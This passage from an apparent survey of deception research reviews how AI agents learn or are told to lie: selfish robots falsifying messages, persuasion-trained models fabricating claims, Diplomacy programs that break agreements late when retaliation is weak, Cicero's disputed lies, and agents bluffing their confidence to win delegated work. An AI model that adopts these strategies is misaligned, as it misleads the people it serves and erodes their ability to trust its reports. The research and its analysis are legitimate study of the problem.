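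The manufacturer is willing to tell the truth as long as the chance of a biased price is at most 1/(2*b*), or one half when *b* = 1. Suppose only one retailer in 32 is unbiased. In each of the first four periods, half of the remaining retailers charge a biased price and lose his advice, so the unbiased share of those who remain doubles each time and reaches one half by the fifth period. By then, 30 of every 31 biased retailers have revealed themselves, most of them over very small stakes. The last one has no later period in which to use his advice, so she charges a biased price when the stake is 256.

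Atakan and colleagues show that the manufacturer wouldn't prefer to expose every biased retailer in the first period. He gains from informing even a biased retailer, and he can't do so credibly once he knows she is biased.

The biased retailer behaves well for a time because she wants the information. The adviser in the investment game wants the receiver's trust, so rising stakes should help there too. If the amounts grow by 20% a round, the threat to ignore him for ever keeps him honest at any δ above about 0.56, compared with 0.67 when the stakes are constant. But the stakes must eventually stop growing, and the threshold then returns to 0.67. If he knows which round is the last, he will lie in it, however slowly the stakes have risen. A receiver who wants honest advice on a large decision therefore needs other large decisions to follow it.

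Rising stakes can leave a receiver worse off against an enemy. If all five rounds in Ettinger and Jehiel's game counted equally, an enemy facing a coarse receiver would do best to lie at once, earning 136 points instead of the 117 he would get by waiting until the fifth round. If the stakes doubled every round, he would earn 1,381 points by waiting and 786 by lying at once. Atakan and colleagues' manufacturer isn't misled this way because he knows how likely a betrayal is in each period and allows for it. Only about a quarter of the receivers in Paris reasoned similarly, and a series of growing successes would have misled the rest more than any other record an enemy could offer.

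Very small stakes can also make an honest adviser's record uninformative. Sobel assumed that a good adviser always tells the truth, as did Benabou and Laroque, but Morris shows that he may lie to protect his reputation. If bad advisers always push for the same action, a good adviser who recommends it sounds like one of them, even when the recommendation is right. An investment adviser might not mention a stock worth buying because dishonest advisers who want to sell their own shares would recommend it too. He has more reason to do this when the current decision matters little compared with later ones. Morris proves that if it matters little enough, no equilibrium conveys any information, so a receiver who starts with too small a decision learns nothing about her adviser.

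## Speakers trained on listeners who do not learn from being misled

The receivers in Paris grew more cautious after a sender had deceived them in an important round. A program can do this only if it is trained further or has a memory. If its policy is fixed and it keeps no record of who misled it, past lies don't make it less likely to believe the next one. Each exchange with such a listener is in effect a one-shot interaction, however often the speaker meets it. Two experiments trained speakers against listeners of this kind, one with simulated robots and one with language models.

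### Robots that pool what they see

Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained teams of simulated robots to divide up work on a grid. In one task, six robots had to visit every free cell, and a robot earned a reward of 1 whenever it moved into a cell that no robot had visited. Each robot saw only the area around it and the cells it had visited, so it depended on messages to know where the others had been.

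The robots communicated through a graph neural network, whose connections linked robots within range of each other. At every step, each robot turned what it saw into a list of numbers and sent the list to its neighbours, who passed it on. Each robot combined the messages it received, applied learned weights to the result, and used it to choose a move. A listener therefore received a blend of reports that did not identify the senders.

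The whole chain from one robot's view to another robot's move is a single calculation. The training program could therefore work out how a small change in a message would change each listener's move. Blumenkamp and Prorok first used this to train a team whose shared policy maximised the total reward of its members. They then replaced one member with a selfish robot that had its own parameters, θⁿ, and froze the team's policy. They updated the selfish robot in the direction

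$$g^n = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j} \nabla_{\theta^n} \log \pi^j(a^j \mid z)\; A^n(s)\Big]$$

Here *A*ⁿ measures how much better the selfish robot did than expected, and the sum runs over the moves *a* of every robot *j* on the grid, including its own. When the selfish robot did better than expected, training adjusted its messages to make its teammates more likely to repeat the moves that had helped it. Its reward had no term for harming or influencing them.

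### What the selfish robot gained

Blumenkamp and Prorok used two other tasks. In split coverage, robots earned rewards only in the right-hand half of the grid, which they had to reach through a single gap. In path planning, each of 16 robots in a warehouse earned 1 for every step it spent at its own goal, up to a total of 50, and no two robots could occupy the same cell. The table gives the average reward per robot over 100 episodes.

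| Task | Robot | Selfish robot cannot communicate | Selfish robot communicates | After the team trains again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Selfish | 45.5 | 103.7 | 32.9 |
| Coverage | Teammates | 58.6 | 45.6 | 60.8 |
| Split coverage | Selfish | 27.6 | 90.9 | 10.4 |
| Split coverage | Teammates | 47.5 | 34.8 | 50.8 |
| Path planning | Selfish | 17.8 | 37.7 | 5.6 |
| Path planning | Teammates | 28.0 | 8.9 | 27.1 |

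Communicating raised the selfish robot's reward by 128% in coverage, 229% in split coverage and 112% in path planning. In split coverage, its five teammates lost about 64 points in total and it gained 63, which is almost exactly a transfer. In path planning, its 15 teammates lost about 287 points in total and it gained only 20. The selfish robot can cover ground that a misled teammate leaves uncovered, but no robot gains from the time a misled teammate spends away from its goal.

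To find out whether the messages were false, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a separate network to reconstruct what a cooperative robot saw from the message it sent. Given the selfish robot's messages, this network produced maps and goals that did not match the real ones. The team's code had given each message an accepted meaning, so these messages were lies in Sobel's sense.

A mismatch alone could also mean that the selfish robot was sending signals the network couldn't interpret. But Blumenkamp and Prorok reconstructed each listener's picture of the ground the team had covered, and it became wrong when the selfish robot communicated. This is direct evidence of deception, which nobody had looked for in Cleanup and Harvest.

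The robot lied only when there was something to compete for. When Blumenkamp and Prorok walled it into a half of the grid that its teammates didn't need, its communication made no difference to anyone's reward.

The selfish robot also interacted with the same teammates for hundreds of steps in the coverage tests. Training for path planning used a discount factor of 0.99, as in Cleanup and Harvest. Long interaction and a high discount factor didn't deter the robot from lying, because a lie at one step did not change how its teammates treated its next message.

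### When the team trains again

Blumenkamp and Prorok then let the team continue training with the selfish robot present. The teammates recovered most of what they had lost, and the selfish robot ended up with less than it had earned without communicating. In split coverage, the teammates averaged 50.8, much better than babbling, since a team with no communication averaged 38.9. They had apparently learned to disregard the false messages while still using each other's. Blumenkamp and Prorok don't explain how the robots did this when the messages were blended, but the selfish robot's contributions may have had a recognisable form.

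Retraining the listeners stopped the robot's lies from working but did not make the robot honest. Blumenkamp and Prorok left joint training of the robot and listeners to future work, so their results don't show whether the robot would have responded with better lies or with the truth.

*A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication* (2023) proposes a defence that needs no further training, for a similar coverage task. Each robot keeps a record of what its neighbours have done and uses that record to judge how far to trust them. This would give the listeners a form of the memory they lacked, so the selfish robot could lose their trust by misleading them.

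### Language models that compete for approval

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two fairly small open language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches, campaign statements for candidates and social-media posts about news stories. Each prompt supplied a source text, such as a product description, and told the model to stay faithful to it.

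The audience was another language model, GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. The model in training wrote two pitches for the same product. Each character read both, wrote down its thoughts and chose which product to buy. Voters chose between statements, and social-media users chose between posts, in the same way.

El and Zou used this approval to train the model in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, they kept the pitch that most characters preferred, along with the reasoning the model had written before it, and discarded the other pitch. The model then learned to imitate what they had kept, which amounts to a reward of 1 for winning and 0 for losing. In a method they call text feedback, the model also learned to predict what each character had thought of the two pitches.

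After training, each model competed against its untrained version on 1,024 new products, candidates and stories. GPT-4o checked every message against its source. In campaign statements and posts, it flagged any number that the source did not contain. In sales, it looked for conduct that would probably count as unfair or deceptive under American consumer law. El and Zou labelled 20 messages of each kind by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 18. The table lists the figure for rejection fine-tuning before the one for text feedback.

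| Task | Model | Wins against untrained version | Flagged before training | Flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.1%, 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.43%, 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 56.3%, 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.41%, 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 52.4%, 53.0% | 5.70% | 6.97%, 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.2%, 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41%, 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 55.4%, 57.5% | 1.66% | 3.97%, 4.79% |
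| Social media | Llama | 52.8%, 52.4% | 7.78% | 6.64%, 5.53% |

### How much of the rise is deception

El and Zou summarize these results in relative terms, such as a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media. That figure is for Qwen trained with text feedback, whose posts with invented numbers rose from about 17 to about 49 in 1,024. The sales results are much weaker, and Qwen's 57% rise under rejection fine-tuning is only about five more pitches in 1,024.

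The summary also pairs Llama's 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3% gain raised the rate of pitches flagged as deceptive by only 5.7%. Three checks of the untrained Llama's pitches flagged between 1.76% and 2.54% of them, so either rise in deception could be noise.

It is also unclear whether false claims won the approval. Qwen's misleading pitches became more common while its sales barely changed, and Llama's posts became more popular while containing fewer invented numbers. In one of El and Zou's examples, a trained model described a phone-style case for a sports watch as silicone although the source didn't mention the material, which might help to sell it. In another, the model raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80, which is unlikely to win more likes. That change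 looks more like carelessness that no listener could punish.

The training method may also have limited the rise. If 1% of pitches are misleading, about 2% of pairs contain one. Even if the misleading pitch always won, only about 2% of the winners would be misleading, so imitating the winners once would roughly double the rate at most. The rate in Qwen's posts rose by more than that, so Qwen probably learned something more general than repeating its successful inventions, perhaps a vivid style that makes figures more likely.

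El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience of demographic profiles, such as a 27-year-old man on a low income. The trained models again won more often, but false claims rose less consistently. Misleading sales pitches increased by 18% on average, while invented numbers in campaign statements didn't increase.

El and Zou also showed 38 people sales pitches from the untrained Llama model and from the one trained with text feedback. People preferred the trained model's pitches in 56.2% of 925 choices. This shows that the training made pitches more persuasive to people, but not that the false ones persuaded them. El and Zou suggest that real users, who know things the source text doesn't contain, might penalise fabrication and so reduce the problem.

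### A prosecutor rewarded for the juror's belief

The closest independent test found a much larger effect. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, had small Qwen models play the prosecutor in criminal cases heard at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. A larger model played a juror and gave its probability of convicting. The prosecutor spoke three times, and its reward was the change in this probability plus a small bonus for correct formatting. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so a second program could check claims against it to identify fabrications.

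The smaller prosecutor raised a stubborn juror's probability of guilt from 0.1 to 0.59 before training and to 0.96 afterwards. Its fabricated claims rose from about one per case to more than six. After training, it fabricated something in nearly all cases with this juror and in 73% of cases with a juror who began at 0.5. Fabrication also increased in two settings where the models had not trained, selling houses and giving nutrition advice.

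Wei and colleagues checked which of 42 persuasive strategies were associated with the largest shifts in belief, after accounting for differences between cases, models and prompts. Misrepresentation and false information were among the most effective, but so were some honest strategies, including logical argument. The prosecutor could earn the reward without lying, but had no reason to prefer an honest strategy over a dishonest one that worked equally well.

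Some of the false claims were errors. When Wei and colleagues asked the prosecutor model whether each of its fabrications was true of the case, it accepted some as true, and more often the longer it had trained. A fabrication the model takes for a fact isn't a lie in Sobel's sense, but it can mislead the juror just as well and earns the same reward. Training the model to recognise fabrications made it almost perfect at this test, but it still used misleading and coercive strategies about as often as before.

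It worked better to subtract 0.3 from the prosecutor's reward for each kind of forbidden strategy it used. Using three kinds would have cancelled the most it could gain from the stubborn juror. The penalty cut the number of forbidden strategies per case by more than half, but the shift in belief then improved by only about a quarter during training. The penalty resembles Kartik's cost of lying, except that it comes from an auditor instead of the speaker's conscience. However, it applied only once to each kind of strategy, so a second fabrication in the same case added no further penalty.

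### What the listeners could check

Blumenkamp and Prorok's robot earned a reward for a message its teammates believed only if their response left it more ground or a clearer path. El and Zou's models, like the café's adviser, earned approval only when the audience took one particular action. Neither the robot's reward nor the models' depended on whether the listener was better informed afterwards.

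The listeners couldn't check what they were told. A robot couldn't see which cells its teammates had visited, and a simulated buyer read the two pitches without the product description. The buyer never received the product, so it couldn't discover that the case wasn't made of silicone. Even a listener that had discovered a lie couldn't have used the knowledge, because the robots' policy was frozen and the buyers carried nothing over from one purchase to the next.

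Jaques and colleagues argued that listeners can ignore worthless messages. These listeners could ignore a message only if their existing policies already led them to, and the robots had learned those policies among honest teammates. Unlike many of Gneezy's human senders, the selfish robot also had no reason to be honest with a listener that could never catch it lying.

The robot gained much more from lying than El and Zou's models did from any false claims. It had millions of training steps to find the messages that worked best on a fixed team, and the training program could trace their effect on every listener. El and Zou's models wrote mostly accurate messages to begin with, and learned only to imitate the ones their audience preferred. Wei and colleagues' prosecutors, which trained for 100 rounds of trial and error, fall between the two.

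### Lying about a private calendar

*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured what language models gain from lying by telling them to deceive, rather than by training them. In the task that best isolates the effect, two AI assistants arrange a meeting for their employers, and each sees only its own employer's calendar. Each employer's preferred time clashes with an appointment the other already has, and exactly one of the eight possible times suits both.

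When both assistants were told to represent their employers accurately, the one that spoke first got its preferred time in 2.7% of runs, and nearly all other runs ended in the compromise. When the first speaker was allowed to make false statements, it got its preferred time in 69.7% of runs, and 13.4% of runs ended with no meeting.

This difference overstates the value of lying, because the deceptive assistant was also instructed to hold out for its preferred time. A fairer comparison is with assistants that had the same instruction but had to persuade without inventing anything. They got their preferred time in 36.3% of runs, but 34.9% of runs ended with no meeting. On average, holding out gained nothing unless the assistant could also lie. With a preferred time scored as 1, an acceptable one as 0.5 and anything else as 0, the assistants that held out without inventing anything averaged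 0.506, compared with 0.511 for the accurate assistants and 0.782 for the deceptive ones.

The effect was clearest when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the listener. It gave up its employer's time in about 1% of runs when the other assistant could only argue, and in 53% when the other could lie. It usually responded to argument by offering the compromise. But the other assistant could make that offer seem useless by falsely saying its employer was busy at the compromise time, which the listener could not check. Smith and colleagues also found that deception worked better than persuasion or threats when agents sought approval from an AI reviewer.

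These models followed instructions to deceive, so the results measure what an agent gains by trying to deceive, not whether a reward would teach it to deceive. Each run was also a single encounter. Assistants that arranged meetings every week would have more to lose by lying, but only if the other side eventually learned what had been on the calendar.

Lying seems to help less in ordinary negotiations. In *PieArena* (2026), agents that lied more than their opponents tended to get a slightly larger share of the deal, about 1.9 percentage points more for each standard deviation of difference in lying. This is a correlation across 3,270 runs, so it doesn't show that lying caused the difference.

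### Listeners that adapt

Retraining the robot team restored most of its rewards, but adapting doesn't always help a listener so much. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) models an online market in which sellers can advertise bad products as good. If buyers behave as the language-model buyers did in simulations, each dollar a seller spends on deceptive listings returns 3, compared with 1 for honest listings of good products. Buyers who anticipate the deception refuse everything advertised as high quality, because they expect to lose 4 on each purchase. Deception then stops paying, but honest sellers can no longer sell good products as high quality either. The high-ability Sally had the same problem when Rayco stopped believing anyone.

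Training both sides at once can also leave them worse off overall. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had language models bargain over groceries such as rice and tinned tuna. Untrained models that knew both sides' price limits often misled the other side but gained nothing by it. When only the seller knew both limits, for example, the buyer still got the better share of the deal. Training a model on its own profit made it a stronger and less honest bargainer. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained buyer and seller together, the buyer could adapt, but the pair still settled into aggressive bargaining that favoured the seller and produced less total value than the untrained models had.

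A listener can also have a record of past deception and make little use of it. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) describes a simulated used-car market with twelve sellers, where one operator secretly controlled several sellers and advertised bad cars as better ones. The buyers were language models, and they rated sellers after each purchase. Honest sellers kept nearly perfect ratings while deceptive ones fell to between 0.4 and 0.5, but the buyers did not consistently use this difference. When the operator controlled six sellers, adding a component that made the buyers more sceptical cut the deceptive sellers' share of revenue by roughly 30%.

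## Diplomacy programs that break their agreements

In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) had programs play Diplomacy, a game in which players need allies but can betray them at any time. Unlike the used-car buyers, some of the programs had a fixed rule for responding to a partner that breaks an agreement.

### Promises that nothing enforces

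Seven players command armies and fleets on an old map of Europe. Some provinces contain supply centres, and a player wins by controlling a majority of the centres. Before each turn the players negotiate, usually in private, and then all reveal their moves at once.

Units are equally strong, so two that try to enter the same province block each other. *AI for the board game Diplomacy* (Bachrach and Kramár, 2022) gives the example of a red unit in Burgundy and a blue unit in Gascony that both try to enter Paris. Neither succeeds unless another unit, such as a red one in Picardy, supports it. Players can also support each other's units, which gives them a reason to make deals.

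The rules don't enforce these deals, so the negotiation is cheap talk. A player who has promised support can attack instead. The partner finds out when the moves appear, so monitoring is quick and reliable for them, but players who never heard the private promise can't tell that it was broken. Most messages are promises about the speaker's own next move, and such a promise is a lie in Sobel's sense if the speaker already plans to break it.

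### How the programs make a deal

Kramár and colleagues started with programs that had learned to play without communicating, first by imitating human games and then by reinforcement learning. Each program had one network that suggested moves and another that estimated every player's chance of winning. The researchers froze both networks and added procedures for negotiating agreements about the next turn.

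In the simpler version, peace was the only agreement two players could make. Under it, neither could move into a province the other occupied, enter or hold the other's supply centres, or help anyone else do so. A program simulated the next turn with and without the agreement and offered peace if the agreement raised its chance of winning. The agreement took effect if both sides offered it.

In the other version, a contract listed every move that both sides would make. Each program proposed one contract to each of the other players, then chose one from those it had proposed or received. Two programs had a deal if they chose the same contract. A turn allows at least 10²¹ combinations of moves, so the programs considered only a sample of promising ones. They scored a contract by multiplying the two sides' gains over what each could expect without it.

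Suppose one player has a 10% chance of winning without a deal and the other has 20%. A contract's score is the product of the two players' gains, so one that raises their chances to 16% and 22% scores 6 × 2 = 12, while one that raises them to 14% and 24% scores 4 × 4 = 16. The program ranks the second contract higher, and the partner is also more likely to accept it.

When the programs had to keep their agreements, negotiating helped them win more often. Those that could agree on complete lists of moves won up to 2.49 times as often as programs with the same networks that couldn't communicate. Those that could only agree to peace won up to 56% more often.

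### What deviators gain

Kramár and colleagues then allowed some programs, called deviators, to break their agreements. A simple deviator negotiated like the others but then chose its moves as if it had made no agreement. A conditional deviator assumed that its partner would keep the agreement and looked for the best reply. If Green had agreed to move from Brest to Gascony, for example, the deviator could plan around that move. It broke the agreement whenever it expected a forbidden move to work out better than the best permitted one.

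The researchers ran 10,000 games for each mix of deviators and honest negotiators, with one to six deviators among the seven players. Conditional deviators won two to three times as often as the honest programs. The honest programs always acted as if their partners would comply. They kept making agreements with players that had just broken one, so, like the frozen robot team, they could lose to the same trick repeatedly.

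### Ignoring a deviator or punishing it

A program with the first defence negotiated normally until a partner broke an agreement with it, then refused all agreements with that partner for the rest of the game. This is similar to the grim trigger in the investment game.

The second defence was to act against the deviator as well. A sanctioning agent normally chose the move that gave it the best chance of winning, *V*ᵢ. After player *j* had broken an agreement with it, it chose the move with the highest value of

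$$V_i - \alpha V_j$$

where *V*ⱼ is the deviator's chance of winning and α sets how much the agent cares about reducing it. Kramár and colleagues set α to 1. Suppose one move would leave the agent with a 20% chance and the deviator with 30%, while another would leave them with 17% and 20%. The first scores −10 and the second −3, so the agent gives up three percentage points of its own chance to take ten from the deviator.

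Refusing to deal greatly reduced the conditional deviators' advantage and in some mixes of players reversed it, but deviators could still win more often when few players used this defence. Sanctions worked better. When sanctioning agents outnumbered the deviators, each deviator won much less often than each sanctioning agent. Both defences preserved the benefits of negotiation, because agents using them treated honest partners exactly as before.

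Ignoring a deviator is the weaker defence because it takes away only future deals with one player. The deviator can still attack and make deals with players it hasn't betrayed. The adviser whose client invested without his help was in a similar position, since he lost nothing he needed by being ignored. A sanction also reduces what the deviator could have won on its own.

But sanctions also hurt the agent that imposes them, and these agents followed a fixed rule to impose them whether or not it was in their interest. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of sanctioning agents is only near an equilibrium. An agent that kept learning might start breaking its own agreements, or stop punishing others when doing so hurt its own position. Bachrach and Kramár warn that cooperation could gradually erode this way. They suggest that agents may also need to meet over several games or have a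 reputation system.

### A deviator that waits

The conditional deviators broke agreements for even a slight gain, so they often provoked punishment early in the game. Kramár and colleagues therefore designed a "learned deviator" to do as well as possible against six sanctioning agents. It kept all its agreements until a turn when the immediate gain from breaking one was above a set threshold and the other players' ability to retaliate was below a second threshold. From then on it behaved like a conditional deviator.

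The measure of retaliation was low if none of the deviator's partners had much chance of winning, or if one partner was so far ahead of the remaining players that it would probably have opposed the deviator anyway. Learning meant testing many pairs of thresholds, with more than 40,000 games for each pair, to find the pair that won most often.

| Result for the learned deviator | Peace agreements | Complete lists of moves |
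|---|---|---|
| How much more often it won than a sanctioning agent | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Agreements it kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn when it broke an agreement | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games in which it did so | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Share of those games that it won | 53.1% | 52.6% |

An advantage of 1.7% means that, if every game had a single winner, the deviator would win about 14.5% of games and each of the others about 14.3%. Punishment had removed nearly all of the gain from breaking agreements, and the deviator had become honest almost all the time. The sanctioning agents' networks were frozen, like those of the robot team, but the agents remembered who had betrayed them and responded before the game ended. The deviator's losses therefore counted in the results used to set its thresholds.

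When the learned deviator broke an agreement, more than four-fifths of the game had usually passed. A liar has less to lose near the end, as in the advice game that unravels from a known last round. But Diplomacy games have no fixed last turn. The deviator waited until its opponents could do little to hurt it, which tends to happen late in the game, and didn't use the turn number to decide. Kramár and colleagues note that human players sometimes do the same, keeping their promises until a crucial betrayal late in the game.

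The high rate of kept agreements makes the deviator look safer than it was. Programs can make agreements every turn, and they presumably lose little by keeping many of them. The deviator saved its betrayals for moments when they mattered, and it won more than half of the games in which it betrayed someone. It may already have been winning many of those games, so the betrayals might not explain all of the wins.

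The sanctioning agents also never anticipated a betrayal. A program that became cautious beforehand, as some of the receivers in Paris did, might refuse late agreements with a strong player. It would then avoid betrayal but also miss some deals that the other player would have kept.

### How Meta tried to keep Cicero truthful

In 2022, Meta introduced Cicero, which negotiated with people in ordinary English. Over 40 games in an anonymous online league, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

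Its developers favoured honesty for much the same reason as Jaques and colleagues. Answering questions on Reddit as MetaAI_Official, they explained that the best players lie very rarely because lying destroys the trust they have built. Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie* reports that strong players are more often honest, and that casual players lie partly because they lack the skill to win by planning.

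The forum essay *We need to talk about Cicero* quotes Meta's statement that Cicero considered dialogue only in terms of moves for the current turn. It did not model how a message might affect its relationship with a player later in the game, so the risk of losing influence couldn't deter it from lying in the way that expected punishment deterred the learned deviator.

Meta tried to build honesty into the messages instead. The human games that Cicero learned from contained many lies, so the developers trained its language model on a subset they considered truthful. A separate planning component worked out the moves that Cicero and the other player were likely to make, which Meta called an intent, and the language model wrote messages to match it. The developers also filtered the messages. Noam Brown, a member of the team, told Screenshot that the filters removed the most extreme deception,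 but that the program would still strategically leave out information (*Meta's new AI can deceive and beat humans*).

### Did Cicero lie or change its mind?

Meta's researchers described Cicero as "largely honest and helpful" and said it would never intentionally backstab an ally. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) examined transcripts of its games and disputed this in *AI Deception*.

In the main example, Cicero, playing as France, discussed with Germany a move into the North Sea, then promised to support England there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. In another case, it agreed with England to keep an area free of troops, but soon proposed to Germany that they attack England. As Austria, it broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia and explained that it had expected Russia to betray it.

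The developers replied to such accusations that Cicero might change its mind about its moves but did not intentionally lie to mislead opponents. This is plausible in the Russian case, where Cicero claimed it had attacked because it feared an attack, although a language model's explanation is weak evidence of why the program moved as it did. Park and colleagues argue that a change of mind can't explain the North Sea case, because Cicero had planned the attack with Germany before it made the promise to England.

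*We need to talk about Cicero* points out that the reply could still be technically correct. Cicero updated its intent whenever it sent or received a message, so it might have planned to attack England, then to help, and then to attack again, with each message matching its plan at that moment. But the essay calls this an absurd way to think about deception, because a plan that changes every few messages is hardly an intention.

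The intents behind each message would show whether Cicero lied in Sobel's sense. Whatever those intents were, England ended up with a false belief that helped Cicero, and Cicero told Germany but not England when its plan changed. Kramár and colleagues' conditional deviators similarly accepted agreements exactly as honest programs did and decided only afterwards whether to keep them. Making messages match the current plan therefore gives a partner little protection if the speaker can change the plan without warning.

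Cicero also told a lie unrelated to any change of plan. After a technical failure took it offline for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been, and Cicero replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. An intent contains only moves in the game, so matching messages to intents could not have prevented this lie. Park and colleagues suggest that the lie may have made the other player more trusting by making Cicero seem human.

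It is less clear how much Cicero gained from misleading people. Park and colleagues say repeated deception helped it win the game against England and Germany by a wide margin. But *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) found that although Cicero could win most games, it had not mastered communication and persuasion. Its strength at planning moves may explain many victories that seem to result from deception.

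*Should I Trust You?* (2025) detects possible deception by comparing the moves a proposal asks a player to make with the moves Cicero would predict for that player. A mismatch can be a sign that the proposal is a trap. Unlike a sanction, this check can work before anyone is betrayed, although an honest but unusual proposal could presumably also look suspicious.

### Broken promises by general-purpose language models

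Newer language models can play Diplomacy without special training. The online publication Every ran dozens of games between leading models in 2025. Every's *Would Your LLM Ever Lie to You?* reports that OpenAI's o3 maintained false alliances for dozens of turns before betraying its partners, while Anthropic's Claude models kept preferring peace even when this meant certain defeat. These descriptions suggest that models differ in how readily they exploit trust, but they don't establish how often each one did so.

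*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) counted broken promises more systematically. Four models each played eight games as France. One copy of GPT-4o identified the promises in France's messages, and another checked whether France's next orders fulfilled them. On average, the share of promises broken ranged from 35.2% for Gemini-2.5-Flash to 51.2% for Kimi-K2. The table shows how often the models broke each kind of promise.

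| Model | Not to attack | Not to interfere | To attack together | To support a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

Duffy and colleagues take this pattern as a sign that the models understood which promises would limit them most. A simpler explanation is that a player can keep a promise not to interfere by doing nothing, while a promise of support requires a correct order. The game rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders as invalid, and the models had particular trouble with support orders. The researchers counted a failure to act as a broken promise, so some of the betrayals they recorded were probably mistakes. A deliberate breach is easier to identify in a matrix game, where a model announces one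 of a few moves and then chooses one.

The judging was also only moderately consistent once chance agreement is taken into account. In a check of 50 messages, three runs of the judge at different settings agreed 84% of the time. Duffy and colleagues report averages over whole games, so their figures don't show whether the models waited until the end to break their promises, as the learned deviator did.

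In a separate experiment, the researchers tested what a lie could achieve in a single round of negotiation. A model playing as Turkey was assigned a method of persuasion and had to use it to win over six hostile players, all controlled by Mistral-Small. Lies and sincere apologies worked much better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. The experiment ended after that round, so Turkey never had to face a player that had discovered the lie.

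## An AI agent that reports its confidence to the same user

A Diplomacy player learns that a partner has broken a promise as soon as the moves are revealed, but a user who relies on an AI agent's stated confidence has weaker evidence of dishonesty. If a coding agent says it is 85% sure that it can build a feature and then fails, it may have exaggerated or been honest and unlucky. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) worked out how an agent that wants work would exploit this uncertainty, and then had a language model play the agent.

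### When to delegate

The agent and the user interact for two rounds, with a new task in each. Each task is either easy, with an 85% chance that the agent would succeed, or hard, with a 15% chance. Only the agent knows which it is. It reports high or low confidence, and the user then either delegates the task or does it herself. She finds out whether the agent can do the task only if she delegates it.

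In the version Arghal and colleagues used for their experiment, a finished task is worth 1.00 to the user. Doing it herself always works but takes effort worth 0.50, leaving her 0.50. Delegating it costs a fee of 0.10, which she pays even if the agent fails. If the agent's chance of success is *p*, her expected gain from delegating is *p* − 0.10, so she should delegate only when *p* is above 0.60. Delegating an easy task gives her an expected 0.75, and delegating a hard one 0.05. The agent earns the fee for every task she delegates and nothing for the others so, like the café's adviser, it gains from the same action whatever the truth.

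The user doesn't know whether the agent is honest or strategic, or how able it is. An honest agent always reports the truth, while a strategic one sends whichever report earns it more over the two rounds. An able agent finds 80% of tasks easy, and a less able one finds 20% easy.

Suppose she thinks each of these possibilities is equally likely, so that half of all tasks are easy, and strategic agents always say "high". She then hears "high" for every easy task and for half of the hard ones. Two-thirds of the tasks rated "high" are easy, and the agent succeeds at about 62% of them overall, just above her threshold. She is right to delegate these tasks, but she gains only 0.0125 a task compared with doing everything herself. She would gain 0.125 if all agents were honest, so the bluffs remove nine-tenths of the benefit. If she thought fewer than four in nine agents were honest, she would stop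 delegating.

### Why honest reporting unravels

Suppose instead that the user believes every report. When an agent reports high confidence and then fails, she assumes the task was easy and the agent was unlucky. Every kind of agent fails 15% of easy tasks, so the failure doesn't change her opinion of the agent.

The report itself changes her opinion of the agent, because able agents have easy tasks more often. If she initially gives the agent a 50% chance of being able, "high" raises this to 80% and "low" reduces it to 20%. An agent with a hard task that truthfully reports "low" earns nothing and looks less able. If it bluffs, it earns 0.10 and looks more able, even if it fails. Bluffing is therefore better for the agent, so the user can't be right to believe every report. The argument is simpler in the last round, because the agent has no later fee to protect.

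In the investment game, a loss after "good" advice proved that the adviser had lied. In Benabou and Laroque's model, honest mistakes slowed the discovery of a liar, but here they hide the lie completely as long as the user trusts the agent. A failure lowers the agent's reputation for honesty only if the user suspects bluffing, and she has reason to suspect it only if some agents bluff.

How often strategic agents bluff depends on how a failure would affect the user's trust. If she would keep delegating after a failure even knowing that all strategic agents bluff, they always bluff. If one failure would end her trust, bluffing on a hard task earns the agent one fee now but carries an 85% chance of losing the next. Even then, the agent always bluffs unless the second round matters at least 1.18 times as much as the first. A single future round would not normally matter that much, but Arghal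 and colleagues use the second round to represent all later interactions.

Even a more patient agent bluffs some of the time. In the example with even odds, the equations imply that it bluffs on about 65% of hard tasks. If strategic agents bluffed less, more of the "low" reports would come from them. A user who heard "low" would then not trust the agent enough to delegate in the next round, so telling the truth would earn the agent nothing in either round.

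The proof assumes that in the last round the two sides do not settle for an outcome when another would make both better off. Without this assumption, the user could trust an agent that had said "low" and refuse to deal with one that had said "high". Truthful reporting could then be possible, but only if the agent earned exactly the same from either report.

### A report that prevents its own test

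A strategic agent can also protect its reputation by saying "low" about a hard task, because the user then does the task herself and never sees the agent fail. Cautious advice is hard to test in other models too. In *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (2025), safe advice produces no evidence about the expert, while risky advice is tested when the client follows it. *Reputation without a Control Group* (Lashkery and Lukyanov, 2026) studies an adviser who warns that a task is difficult. If workers respond by taking great care, they protect the project but learn little about whether the warning was right.

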